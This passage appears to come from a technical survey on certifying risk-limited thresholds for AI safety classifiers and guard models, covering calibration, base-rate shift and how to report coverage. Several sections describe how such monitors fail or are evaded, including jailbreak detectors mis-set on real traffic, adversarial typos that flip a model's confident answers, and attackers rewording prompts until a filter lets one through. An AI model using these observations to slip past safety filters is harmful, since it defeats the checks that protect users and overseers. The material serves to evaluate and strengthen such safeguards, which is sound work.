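An operator can make the same check with one labelled sample. If no threshold comes close to the required ratio, the problem is the score or the share of unsafe cases. If a threshold's observed risk is below the limit but the threshold fails the test, the availability calculation gives the number of labels needed to determine whether it meets the limit. If the observed risk stops falling as the threshold tightens, someone should read the accepted errors, because confident mistakes and wrong labels look the same in the numbers.

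### What raises coverage in each case

When the score doesn't separate safe from unsafe cases well enough, the remedy is a better model or better information. Messoudi and Mansar fine-tuned Kev, the small open decision model, on about 10,000 labelled examples, which took 37 minutes on one graphics card. Of the 36 combinations of six datasets and six risk limits, the number certified rose from 13 to 31. The operator can also confine automatic decisions to traffic where unsafe cases are rarer or the score works better, such as the English prompts in the example.

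When a shortage of labels is the obstacle, the operator can reduce the number needed. The test counts only accepted cases, so the operator can score a random sample of traffic and label only the prompts that fall below the most lenient candidate threshold. For the example's threshold at 0.01, this cuts the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of passing at 5% from about 1,600 to 630. Testing fewer candidates also helps. In the ShiftGuard experiment, a single threshold fixed in advance would have needed 59 accepted images without an error, but correcting for 315 rules raised the requirement to 171.

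If several groups need certificates, Priye and colleagues suggest giving larger shares of δ to the groups that are close to passing, as long as the shares are fixed beforehand and still add up to δ. In their simulations, this raised average coverage by 3.8 percentage points when they knew the true error rates and by 1.1 points when they had to estimate them. Merging groups provides more labels for each certificate, but it can hide a dangerous group inside the merged one. For requests to a digital assistant, forbidding merges between different kinds of request reduced coverage by 17 to 25 points.

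Choosing carefully which groups to merge helps little when the score is poor. In the same simulations, it raised coverage over a simple even split by about 11 points with a strong score, by less than one point with a weak score, and by almost nothing with an uninformative one. The model also limited coverage in the tests on real tasks. A gate for an AI agent's tool calls had full coverage at a 30% error limit and almost none at 10%, while a classifier for online comments kept high coverage at 10%.

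Catching confident errors requires a second signal that fails on different cases. Phillips and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations to predict whether its answer was correct, and combined its output with the entropy scores. This lowered the risk floor for Ministral 8B and usually improved coverage for the other models. The main exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where adding the classifier did not reliably improve results.

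Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B check answers for unsupported claims with and without reasoning, then averaged the two scores. With false alarms held to 1%, the model caught 39.2% of the bad answers with reasoning and 51.8% without it. The averaged score caught 58.0% and was as accurate as reasoning alone. Telling the model to flag a text only if it was at least 90% certain also helped. On ToxicChat, this instruction raised the share of unsafe prompts caught with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but classifying without reasoning still worked better overall.

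People who know the policy but can't see the classifier's score should check for wrong labels in all the certification cases that the candidate thresholds would accept, including those labelled safe. They should finish before anyone runs the test. If the reviewers disagree on more than a few per cent of those cases, a 1% limit has no clear meaning until someone rewrites the policy.

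## Whether a threshold set on development data holds on new data

A certificate covers new cases only if they come from the same source as the certification data. Operators often want to use a filter in another language, or on agent logs instead of chat prompts, before anyone has labelled examples from the new source. The best practical argument for calibration is that the old threshold keeps its meaning if a confidence of 0.9 also means 90% accuracy on the new data. With an uncalibrated score, the same threshold may accept a very different share of cases.

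### Calibration during training

The best evidence for this argument comes from *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small guard model on 1,000 safety cases. It turned each case into several versions, such as a user prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. For each version, a calibration term in the training loss compares the model's confidence with the average probability that the model gives the correct label on other versions of the same case. The term penalises gaps of more than five percentage points and weights overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

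Pham and colleagues then chose the confidence threshold that gave the highest F1 score on development data with coverage of at least 80%. They applied it unchanged to three benchmarks whose formats or policies were absent from the training data. One is ATBench, and in the other two, the model must judge whether behaviour breaks a policy supplied with the case. The table compares the full model with a version trained without the calibration loss.

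| Benchmark | ECE without the loss | ECE with it | Coverage without | Coverage with | F1 on accepted cases without | F1 on accepted cases with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 26.4% | 7.9% | 34.1% | 73.3% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 38.1% | 10.0% | 41.9% | 78.4% | 79.9% | 67.2% |
| DynaBench | 25.4% | 5.9% | 40.7% | 75.9% | 85.4% | 82.3% |

With the calibration loss, coverage stayed close to the 80% target. Without it, the same procedure would have sent about 60% of cases to reviewers. However, the decisions accepted with the loss were worse on all three benchmarks. Some decline is expected, because a model that accepts twice as many cases also accepts harder ones. But the threshold was chosen without a risk limit, so the experiment is evidence that coverage is stable, not that the error rate is. On PolicyGuardBench, referring about a fifth of cases raised F1 only from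 64.8% to 67.2%, so the model's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes there.

Post-hoc calibration could not have produced this result. Pham and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on development data brought ECE to between 12% and 22%, but it would have left the coverage of the model trained without the calibration loss at 34% to 42%, because it doesn't change the order of the cases. The calibration loss can change coverage because it changes the model's weights, and with them that order.

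### Thresholds reused on another task

Fitting a new post-hoc map to the new data can help the old threshold transfer. Shen tested this with five of the small models that answered multiple-choice questions. For each model, Shen chose a threshold on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge with an error limit of 20%, then reused it on TruthfulQA. Shen ran the test once with raw confidence and once with confidence scaled by a separate temperature for each task.

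| Model | Coverage, raw | Error rate, raw | Coverage, temperature per task | Error rate, temperature per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

All five raw thresholds led to error rates above the 20% limit on TruthfulQA. With separate temperatures, four still did and the fifth accepted nothing. Calibration made a large difference only for Gemma3-12B, whose error rate fell almost to the limit. Qwen2.5-7B is an example of why the other thresholds failed. It answers 88% of the ARC questions correctly, so a threshold that accepts nearly everything meets the limit on ARC. The same threshold also accepts nearly everything on TruthfulQA, where the model is right only 69% of the time.

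The test is a little unfair to calibration. Shen's thresholds were the lowest that met the limit on ARC, but someone who trusts calibrated probabilities would accept only answers with a confidence of at least 0.80. That rule would have been safer, though it would probably have left the weaker models with few answers to accept. It would still have needed as many labels. The TruthfulQA temperatures came from 200 labelled TruthfulQA questions, which could have been used to set a new threshold directly, as could the 100 labelled fields in the VERDICT experiments.

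### Other languages and typing errors

Brom and Weigang used the same requests to a digital assistant in 52 combinations of language and region. They chose each threshold for Jev on a different sample of 1,000 requests in American English, aiming for at least 95% accuracy among accepted answers, and applied the thresholds to the other 51 versions. The target was met in only 8 of them. In each of the other 43, between 31% and 100% of the thresholds gave accuracy below 95%. Learn then Test did no better than the simpler rules for choosing a threshold.

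Jev's ECE was between 0.009 and 0.030 in every version, so poor overall calibration did not cause the failures to meet the 95% accuracy target. In English, the thresholds accepted more than 99% of the requests, and 96.2% of the accepted answers were right, 1.2 percentage points above the target. The accepted answers met the target in every version where Jev's accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than in English, and in no others.

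Calibrated probabilities could have helped more than these results suggest, because the test kept the thresholds fixed. With an ECE of only 0.030, Jev's average confidence must have fallen by roughly as much as its accuracy. An operator could therefore have raised the threshold in each language until the average confidence of the accepted answers reached 95%, which requires no labels. But with that ECE, accuracy at high coverage could still be about three percentage points below the 95% target.

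Typing errors often made thresholds fail, as a new language did. Brom and Weigang set thresholds on clean English and Portuguese text and tested them under 12 combinations of typos and other noise, such as missing accents and punctuation. Jev lost only 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy on average, but it failed to meet the 95% guarantee in 9 of the 12 conditions, and the fine-tuned version of Laya failed in 11. Adding noise to Laya's training text recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost in Portuguese.

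New requests can differ enough from the development data to make a threshold fail, even when they come from the same dataset. The Learn then Test guarantee held in all 190 evaluations that drew on a fixed pool of items. But when Brom and Weigang tested fine-tuned Laya on about 3,000 Portuguese requests from outside the pool, its accuracy was one percentage point lower, and 30% of the thresholds certified for 99% accuracy fell short of that level.

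A wide margin below the error limit protects against such changes. *CARE* (2026) describes a safety layer for medical summaries that uses certified thresholds to limit omissions. In 20 transfers of these thresholds between datasets, the error rate stayed within a 15% limit 19 times and reached 15.5% once. The error rates on the original data had been well below the limit, which left room for them to rise. However, a threshold with such a wide margin sends more work to people than the limit requires.

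### When only the share of unsafe prompts changes

A change in the share of unsafe prompts can be corrected for exactly if the scores keep the same distribution within each class. Suppose the filter from the 1,000-prompt example goes into a product where 2% of prompts are unsafe, instead of 28.8%. Under this condition, 54.5% of safe prompts and 4.2% of unsafe ones, for example, still score 0.01. Among 10,000 prompts, 200 are then unsafe, and about 8 of those score 0.01.

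| Raw score | Unsafe share at this score, before | Unsafe share at this score, now | Coverage if allowed up to this score | Unsafe share of allowed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | 0.16% | 53.5% | 0.16% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.44% | 78.9% | 0.25% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 1.2% | 90.1% | 0.37% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 7.0% | 96.0% | 0.78% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 31.2% | 100% | 2.0% |

No threshold could meet a 1% limit before, but the filter can now allow the four lowest levels, which gives 96% coverage with 0.8% unsafe. The classifier and its AUROC have not changed.

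The new probabilities follow from the old ones by Bayes' rule. The odds that a prompt is unsafe are the base-rate odds multiplied by how much more often unsafe prompts get that score than safe ones. If the second factor stays the same, only the base-rate odds change, and in log-odds the change is a constant:

logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) + logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate)

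Here the constant is logit(0.02) − logit(0.288) = −3.89 + 0.91, or about −2.99, which divides the odds by about 20. A probability of 60% (odds of 1.5) becomes 7.0% (odds of 0.076). The old probabilities have to be calibrated first, because applying the correction to the raw score of 0.90 gives 31%, more than four times the true share.

Without the correction, the lowest calibrated probability is 3%, so a 1% limit blocks every prompt. After the correction, a 1% cut-off for each prompt allows the two lowest levels, and a 1% limit on the average allows the lowest four. The order of the prompts doesn't change, so recalibration alone can repair this case.

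The error is more dangerous in the other direction, when unsafe prompts become more common. The threshold at 0.01 was certified for a 5% limit on the original traffic, but if half of all prompts were unsafe, 7.1% of the prompts it allowed would be unsafe. Priye and colleagues measured a similar failure with requests to a digital assistant, where the target was 90% accuracy among accepted requests. When the share of requests that fit none of the available options rose to 30%, accuracy fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix raised accuracy to 93.5% but reduced coverage to 45.5%.

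The correction is valid only if the content within each class stays the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this always holds when someone only reweights a dataset by class. It may not hold in real traffic. For example, if crude attacks disappear and subtle ones remain, unsafe prompts become rarer but also score lower, so the formula understates the risk.

### Estimating the new base rate

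The operator also needs to know the new base rate. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts are unsafe, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. The threshold at 0.90 meets the 1% limit only while the base rate is below about 2.6%. The threshold at 0.30 is safer, because even at a base rate of 3.1%, only 0.6% of the prompts it allows would be unsafe. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a similar correction for medical predictions. It fits the constant on one labelled sample, so that the average probability matches the observed rate, then sets the thresholds on a second sample.

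Certifying the threshold at 0.30 directly would take about 1,200 labelled prompts from the accepted group for an 80% chance of passing. That is not much more than the 1,000 labels needed for the base rate, and the test doesn't assume that anything stayed the same between the development data and the new data. The correction is most useful when an operator needs a threshold before the labels arrive, or has many products with different base rates.

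A method called expectation–maximisation, or EM, estimates the new base rate without labels. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested a version that, for a safety filter, would work like this:

1. Take the model's average unsafe probability on the development data as the old base rate, and as the first guess for the new one.
2. Correct the probability of every new prompt with the formula above.
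3. Use the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

EM inherits the model's calibration errors. On a dataset of hateful and offensive posts with simulated changes in the class shares, it lowered Jev's average ECE only from 0.271 to 0.254. Most of the error was present before the shift and could be corrected only with labels. Recalibrating on labelled development data before running EM lowered the average ECE to 0.071.

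Iqbal and colleagues also found that moderate shifts had little effect on thresholds. With a threshold set for 80% coverage, Jev's error rate rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial news and from 3.1% to 3.9% on question types. These results are less reassuring for safety filters because they are averages over 200 random shifts centred on the original class shares, so increases and decreases partly cancel. They also count errors on every class, whereas the risk of a filter that only allows or blocks depends directly on how common unsafe prompts are.

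### Why balanced benchmarks say little about coverage in use

Under the feasibility condition, a 1% limit requires a ratio of 99 on a benchmark where half the cases are unsafe, but only 2.0 where 2% are unsafe. The example's threshold of 0.90 gives a ratio above 2.0. A classifier that cannot decide any cases within the 1% limit on a balanced benchmark may therefore be able to decide nearly all of them within that limit in use.

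Messoudi and Mansar tested the fine-tuned Kev model on ATBench. At the certified threshold, it allowed 89.3% of the safe cases, and 14.6% of the cases it allowed were unsafe. If only 2% of an agent's actions were unsafe and the model allowed the same fraction of each class, about 0.35% of the allowed actions would be unsafe. A benchmark report is much more useful if it gives the fractions of safe and unsafe cases allowed at each threshold, because readers can then work out the risk at their own base rate.

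A low base rate also makes some limits too easy to meet. When 2% of prompts are unsafe, a filter that allows everything already meets a 5% limit. Even at the 1% limit, the threshold at 0.90 lets through 75 of every 200 unsafe prompts. An operator who cares how much unsafe content gets past the filter also needs a limit on the miss rate.

Reweighting can't correct for prompts that differ from those in the benchmark. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. They set thresholds to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated dataset of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better, but the detectors then missed most attacks of some types, including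 types on which they had a high AUROC.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports an even larger change for a filter that checks AI agents by text similarity. The filter raised no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. With the same thresholds on new tasks in new formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's.

### New content and users who adapt

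When the content changes, the same score can correspond to a different risk, and unlabelled data may not reveal this. Priye and colleagues simulated the extreme case, in which the inputs stayed the same but more of the decisions became wrong. Reweighting could not correct for this because it relies on changes in the inputs. When the change affected 5% of outcomes, fresh labels restored the target accuracy but roughly halved coverage, and at 10% the system made no decisions.

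Such changes are also hard to notice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that detecting a new base rate takes fewer labels, because it depends only on how often each label occurs. In Priye and colleagues' simulation, 2,000 labelled checks detected a change affecting 2.5% of outcomes only 11.3% of the time.

Brom and Weigang compared recalibration with new certificates on simulated streams of 9,000 requests to Laya. New topics appeared partway through one stream, and two pairs of labels swapped meanings in the other, much as a rewritten policy can change what counts as unsafe. The table gives the share of 500-request periods after the change in which accuracy among accepted requests was below the promised 95%.

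| Response to the change | New topics | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Re-estimate the accuracy at each confidence level | 57% | 38% |
| Choose a new threshold with Learn then Test every 500 requests | 37% | 21% |

Recalibration helped considerably, and new thresholds helped more. Neither reliably kept risk within the promised limit, because the labels describe traffic from before the latest change. The new thresholds also required people to label many requests, 302 of every 1,000 with new topics and 572 with swapped labels, mostly because the stricter thresholds referred more requests to them.

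After a single move to a new source, about 100 to a few hundred labels are often enough to fit a temperature or a Platt map, which makes the probabilities roughly right again. A new certificate needs at least 59 labeled accepted cases for a 5% limit or 299 for a 1% limit, as calculated earlier, and usually several times more. An operator who serves many languages needs a separate sample for each.

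Users who adapt to the filter pose a different problem, because they choose their next prompts based on what it lets through. Brom and Weigang searched for the typos that most reduced fine-tuned Laya's confidence in its original answer. One typo changed Laya's answer on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests, and three typos changed it on 77.5%. The median confidence in the answers that changed was 0.9999 before the typos, so a stricter threshold would have offered little protection.

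More labels of the same kind don't make a certificate hold against attackers, because a certificate relies on future prompts resembling the labelled ones. An attacker who can try many versions of a prompt will send the one that works. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of safety rules for AI agents, concludes that ordinary calibration "is not a security boundary" under attack. A guarantee would need a proven limit on how much any permitted rewording can raise the miss rate. Testing a fixed set of rewordings gives the miss rate only for that set, and an attacker can use others.

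## When a fixed-risk result should be reported as a diagnostic

Anyone with labelled data can try every threshold and keep the one that gives the most coverage within a risk limit. For the 1,000 example prompts and a 5% limit, the result is 60% coverage, which describes how the classifier did on those prompts. An operator who wants to run a filter at that threshold also needs evidence about future prompts and a plan for the ones the filter doesn't allow. Without these, the result is only a diagnostic. It can help people compare classifiers or plan further tests, but it doesn't guarantee any error rate in use.

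### What a usable operating point needs

A measured point is ready for use when it meets six conditions:

1. The operator fixed the threshold, or a list of candidates and a rule for testing them, before seeing the labels.
2. The labels are fresh, so nobody has already used them to train the classifier, shortlist thresholds or repair an earlier failure.
3. The upper bound on the error rate is within the limit, not just the observed rate.
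4. Coverage reaches a minimum that the operator stated in advance.
5. The test cases resemble the cases the system will face.
6. The system has a defined action for every case it doesn't decide.

If either of the first two conditions fails, a good result may be luck or may follow directly from the choice of threshold. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines classifiers that read a language model's internal activations for signs of risk. On the data used to set the thresholds, they caught 565 of 595 risky cases and flagged 1 of 479 harmless ones. The paper calls these rates "in-calibration diagnostics". Classifiers on two different language models have identical counts, which suggests that the threshold-setting rule produced them.

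A miss rate measured on the same data that set the threshold can differ greatly from one measured on separate data. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) reports a miss rate of 9.7% for predicted collisions when the same data was used for both, and rates from 14% to 88% across versions of the system when the data was separate. The paper warns that these numbers aren't comparable.

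A threshold that catches every known harmful case can still miss new ones. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes setting a guard model's threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful case, and calls this a "zero-miss safety guarantee on the observed dataset". With 300 known harmful cases, the miss rate on new ones could still be about 1%. In the running example, the same rule would block all 1,000 prompts, because 12 unsafe prompts have the lowest score.

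The third condition is easy to confuse with a good test result. For its entropy score, *ShiftGuard* separately reports the 5% limit, an upper bound of 4.03% (from 15 errors among 846 accepted certification images), and an observed test error rate of 2.05% (174 errors among 8,482 accepted images). Only the upper bound certifies the threshold. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of reasoning models, likewise calls its final test coverage and error rate "descriptive". A low observed rate also doesn't show which score is better. ShiftGuard's distance score had the lowest test error rate at the 5% limit, 1.65%, because its certified threshold accepted only 62% of the images.

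A detector can also do well in tests without having an operating point at all. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) measures how well a detector separates safe from unsafe inputs and says that it set no separate threshold. It then outlines how an operator could set one on m fresh safe examples. If a share q of them lies above the threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

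false alarm rate ≤ q + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

With q = 1%, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, the bound is 5.3%. Lowering it to 2% would take about 18,400 examples. According to the paper, a limit on false alarms doesn't limit the miss rate.

*Baszta* (2026), on a Polish safety classifier, gives an example of the fifth condition failing. The classifier's headline result on an adversarial benchmark came from thresholds that flag crime in every safe text. The paper says this setting is not deployable. The developers refitted the model's temperatures and thresholds on a more balanced dataset, which reduced false alarms on safe text to 5.5%. No single setting both beat the rival classifier on the adversarial benchmark and kept false alarms low.

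Some test sets differ from real use on purpose. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a paper on testing self-driving car software, selects risky scenes and says the resulting numbers should be treated as "audit-yield diagnostics" rather than unbiased estimates.

The last condition, a defined fallback, determines the consequences of leaving cases undecided. In the running example, the threshold at 0.01 leaves 600 prompts undecided. If the system blocks them, it blocks 324 of the 712 safe prompts, or 45.5%. If it refers them, people have to review 600 of every 1,000 prompts. Tan adds that sending work to a fallback doesn't guarantee that anyone completes it or does it correctly, so the fallback needs separate evidence that it works.

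A diagnostic can still show that a group exceeds a risk limit. If the true unsafe share of the lowest-scoring group were 1%, fewer than one in a thousand samples of 400 prompts would contain 12 or more unsafe ones. The data are therefore strong evidence that the group exceeds a 1% limit, although they are too weak to certify the threshold at 0.05 for a 5% limit. Operators can also use diagnostics to compare two classifiers on the same cases or to estimate how many labels the next test needs.

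### Requiring coverage as well as low risk

The minimum coverage that Tan sets for a statistical gate is part of a joint requirement:

P( selective risk ≤ α and coverage ≥ c ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here c is the minimum coverage, and the probability is over the random draw of the certification data.

Taken literally, Tan's definition is much harder to satisfy than an ordinary certificate. Learn then Test can certify no threshold at all and still meet its guarantee. Under Tan's definition, that outcome counts as a failure, and failures of this kind and bad thresholds together can occur in at most a share δ of samples. No procedure can meet that limit for a classifier that has no good threshold.

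A workable version certifies a threshold only if it passes both a risk test and a coverage test. For a single threshold fixed in advance, each test can use the full δ, because a threshold that breaks either limit could be certified only by passing the test for that limit.

In the example, the unsafe share at the 0.01 threshold is at most 4.8% and the coverage is at least about 37%, both at 95% confidence. The threshold passes if the operator asked for an unsafe share of at most 5% and coverage of at least 35%. If the operator asked for at least 40% coverage, it fails even though the observed coverage is exactly 40%, because the lower bound is below 40%.

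*When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026), on models trained with automatically checked rewards, requires both low risk and a minimum coverage. It specifies four thresholds before anyone sees the test labels. One has a risk of only 1.08%, but its coverage is below the minimum in every training run, so it isn't an acceptable operating point.

Harikrishnan and colleagues make the same point about their system for business documents. Before fine-tuning, its coverage at a threshold of 0.80 was 29%, 0% and 8% in three settings, and they say the precision reported beside those figures "describes almost no decisions".

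### Empty and nearly empty accepted sets

When a system accepts nothing, its error rate is zero divided by zero, and researchers report it differently. ShiftGuard and Shen call it undefined. *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on restoring images for industrial inspection, makes the certificate fail if a required group has no accepted cases.

In *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record zero risk instead. They tested whether vision-language models can verify claims that one object is to the left or right of another. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) leaves out any point with fewer than 50 accepted answers.

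| Work | If the system accepts nothing | If it accepts very few cases |
|---|---|---|
| *ShiftGuard* | "Not certified", error rate undefined | No certificate below 20 certification cases |
| Messoudi and Mansar | Separate codes for no certificate, no threshold within the limit, and no accepted test cases | Excludes thresholds with fewer than 25 certification cases |
| *SafeRestore* | Certificate fails | No minimum given |
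| *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* | "Trivially safe", no violation | One accepted case is enough to count a violation |
| Xiong and colleagues | Coverage and risk both recorded as zero | No minimum given |
| Ortiz | Point left out | Point left out below 50 accepted answers |

Recording zero risk when a system accepts no claims lowers the average risk. Xiong and colleagues split each dataset at random 300 times and set a 10% risk limit with δ = 0.10. For one model, the average coverage was 1.9%, or about 17 of 900 test claims, and the average recorded risk was 3.7%. If the system accepted nothing in half of the splits, the average risk in the other half would be about 7.4%.

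Xiong and colleagues also counted splits with no accepted claims as meeting the limit. Even so, only 76.3% to 85.7% of splits met it. A valid certificate with δ = 0.10 should keep the true risk within the limit at least 90% of the time. Noise in the small test sets probably explains some of the shortfall. The search likely contributes too, because it compares many thresholds using a bound that is valid for only one. They acknowledge this and claim no guarantee for the whole procedure, so their coverage figures are diagnostics. The comparison between scores is still informative, because every score went through the same search.

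An interval can also mislead when a sample has no errors. Messoudi and Mansar calculated intervals by resampling the test cases, and every resample of an error-free sample is also error-free, so the interval runs from zero to zero. They warn that such an interval doesn't establish zero risk. On WildGuardMix, with the threshold set to 0.05, Span-01 and Jev both have a reported risk of 0.0% and a zero-width interval, but Span-01 allowed only about 4 prompts and Jev about 178. The exact 95% upper bounds on risk are 53% for Span-01 and 1.7% for Jev.

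Requiring a minimum number of accepted cases gives only partial protection. Even with no errors, the 95% upper bound on risk is 13.9% for 20 cases, 11.3% for 25 and 5.8% for 50, so none of these minimums is enough to establish a risk of 5% or less. Ortiz's strictest reported point has 52 accepted answers, just above the 50-case minimum. One of them was wrong, so the observed risk is 1.9%, but the upper bound is 8.8%.

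Leaving out such points keeps readers from trusting them too much, but it also hides the strict end of the curve, which matters most for a low limit. It is better to print every point with its counts and exact bound, and call the risk undefined when the count is zero. Messoudi and Mansar's separate codes are also worth copying because they distinguish data with no acceptable threshold from cases where the threshold merely failed the statistical test.

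### Coverage at a strict limit as the headline

Shen argues that a refusal to certify is "an informative output, not a failure mode". A procedure that always returns a threshold may lead people to deploy a model that shouldn't act alone. Refusals also belong in the headline result because a summary of only the successes can be misleading. For example, Learn then Test has a perfect record at a 5% limit in Messoudi and Mansar's tests, but that record covers only 10 of the 47 pairs of model and dataset.

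*Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) argues that results at low error limits matter more than results at lenient ones, because many real uses can't accept even a 5% error rate.

The same paper gives the main argument against relying on fixed-risk results. If the risk limit is too strict, they become noisy because each overconfident mistake has more weight. In the running example, three more unsafe prompts among the 600 lowest-scoring ones (31 instead of 28) would usually cut coverage at a 5% limit from 60% to 40%. If the true unsafe share is the observed 4.7%, about three in ten new samples of 600 would have at least 31 unsafe prompts. With coverage fixed at 60%, the same three prompts would raise the risk only from 4.7% to 5.2%.

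One response is to report coverage at several risk limits. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), which studies questions about video with sound, reports the maximum achievable coverage at risk limits of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. It uses the maximum so that comparisons between methods don't depend on the choice of threshold. This is reasonable for ranking methods, but it overstates the coverage an operator would get, because nobody can pick the best threshold in advance.

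*CVE-SAI* (2026), on product search, also reports results at several risk limits but certifies the thresholds. Coverage was 31.3% at a 1% limit, 44.5% at 5% and 64.0% at 10%. The study named 5% as its main limit in advance, so nobody could choose a limit after seeing the test coverage. *Instance-preserving graded semantic reporting for surgical action triplets* (2026), on software that describes actions in surgery videos, similarly separates its main comparisons, which use thresholds chosen on development data, from summaries based on observed test outcomes, which it calls "post-hoc diagnostics". A rule that had to give either a complete description or none rejected everything at a 5% limit but had usable thresholds at 10% and 20%.

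Risk at fixed coverage is still informative when no model meets the risk limit. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six language models on checking scientific claims and answering biomedical questions. At 80% coverage, the models were wrong on 46% to 66% of the answers they gave, which is far more informative than a row of blank table entries for a 5% limit. Very low risk can also be misleading. When Abdaljalil et al. removed the step that checks evidence, risk fell to zero in some tests because the system always gave a default answer that happened to match the labels. They interpret those tests "diagnostically rather than comparatively".

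The area under the risk–coverage curve can't replace these numbers. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that one rule can have a better area than another because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, yet still be worse at 80%. An operator who needs 80% coverage should choose the second rule.

The best headline result is therefore whether the classifier met the risk limit its developer set in advance, followed by the risk at a few fixed coverage levels. Readers can then see any refusal, and the comparison doesn't depend entirely on one unstable coverage figure.

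Calling a result "diagnostic" describes how strong the evidence for a number is, not whether the product met its requirement. The developer should first report whether it did, because the word can otherwise excuse a missed requirement. For example, a developer who promised a 1% limit could publish "60% coverage at 5% (diagnostic)" and never mention the 1%. If a result is a diagnostic, the developer should also name the condition that failed, so that readers can distinguish a shortage of labeled examples from a weak classifier.

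Tan's framework enforces this by marking each piece of work READY or NOT READY, depending on whether the required evidence exists. In a trial on the design of a wing spar, some calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the simulation's mesh was fine enough. Tan had required that evidence in advance, so the stress criteria did not pass, and the decision went to engineering judgement.

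### A model report for the 1,000 prompts

Suppose the developer of the example classifier set a main limit of 1% and a secondary limit of 5%, both with δ = 0.05, and listed the five thresholds from strict to lenient before seeing any labels. The filter blocks whatever it doesn't allow. The summary could read:

> We required that at most 1% of allowed prompts be unsafe, and no threshold meets this requirement. Of the 400 lowest-scoring prompts, 12 (3.0%) were unsafe, and the 95% lower bound on the true share is 1.7%. At our secondary limit of 5%, we certify the threshold of 0.01, which allows 40% of prompts and blocks 324 of the 712 safe ones. The 95% upper bound on the unsafe share of allowed prompts is 4.8%. The certificate covers this version of the classifier and traffic like our sample, in which 28.8% of prompts were unsafe. The highest coverage we observed within the 5% limit was 60%,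 with 28 unsafe prompts among 600, but we report this result as a diagnostic because its upper bound of 6.3% exceeds the limit.

The second paragraph is valid only because the developer listed the thresholds beforehand. If the developer had picked 0.01 after looking at the results, the 40% would also be a diagnostic, even with the same counts and a union bound over the five thresholds.

The full curve should accompany the summary, with the counts behind each point:

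| Allow scores up to | Allowed | Unsafe | Coverage | Unsafe share | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 12 | 40% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 600 | 28 | 60% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.30 | 700 | 48 | 70% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| 0.90 | 800 | 108 | 80% | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 288 | 100% | 28.8% | 31.2% |

Readers can use this table to check other limits and find the risk at a fixed coverage. Each bound holds for its own row, so anyone who picks a row after comparing them needs to correct for testing several rows. The coverage figures are also uncertain, by about ±3 percentage points at 40% and 60%. When a coverage level falls within a group of equal scores, ShiftGuard averages the risk over random orderings of the group. In the example, 50% coverage includes all 400 prompts scored 0.01 and a random half of the 200 scored 0.05, with an expected 20 unsafe prompts, or 4.0%.

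It also helps to state the lowest limit that the sample could have certified. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) does this for a compressed medical language model that takes over some decisions from the full-precision version. The formula is the earlier one for the minimum number n of error-free cases, solved for the limit:

lowest certifiable limit = 1 − (δ / G)^(1/n)

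where G is the number of tests that share δ. With 1,250 cases, 50 tests and δ = 0.10, it is about 0.5%. For the 400 lowest-scoring example prompts and a single test at δ = 0.05, it is 0.75%, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the failure at 1%.

Calibration results belong in a separate part of the report because they cover all prompts, not just the allowed ones. Platt scaling lowers ECE from 0.072 to 0.011 and the Brier score from 0.096 to 0.085. These figures come from the prompts used to fit the map, so they are also diagnostics, and the developer should repeat the measurements on new prompts. Messoudi and Mansar report both measures with intervals, alongside the AUROC.

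Readers need a way to check that the developer fixed the thresholds first. ShiftGuard records digital fingerprints of its model and settings so others can confirm which versions the evaluation used, but it states that saved files can't fully prove the order of the researchers' steps. Publishing a dated list of thresholds, limits and minimum coverage before anyone labels the certification set would be stronger evidence.
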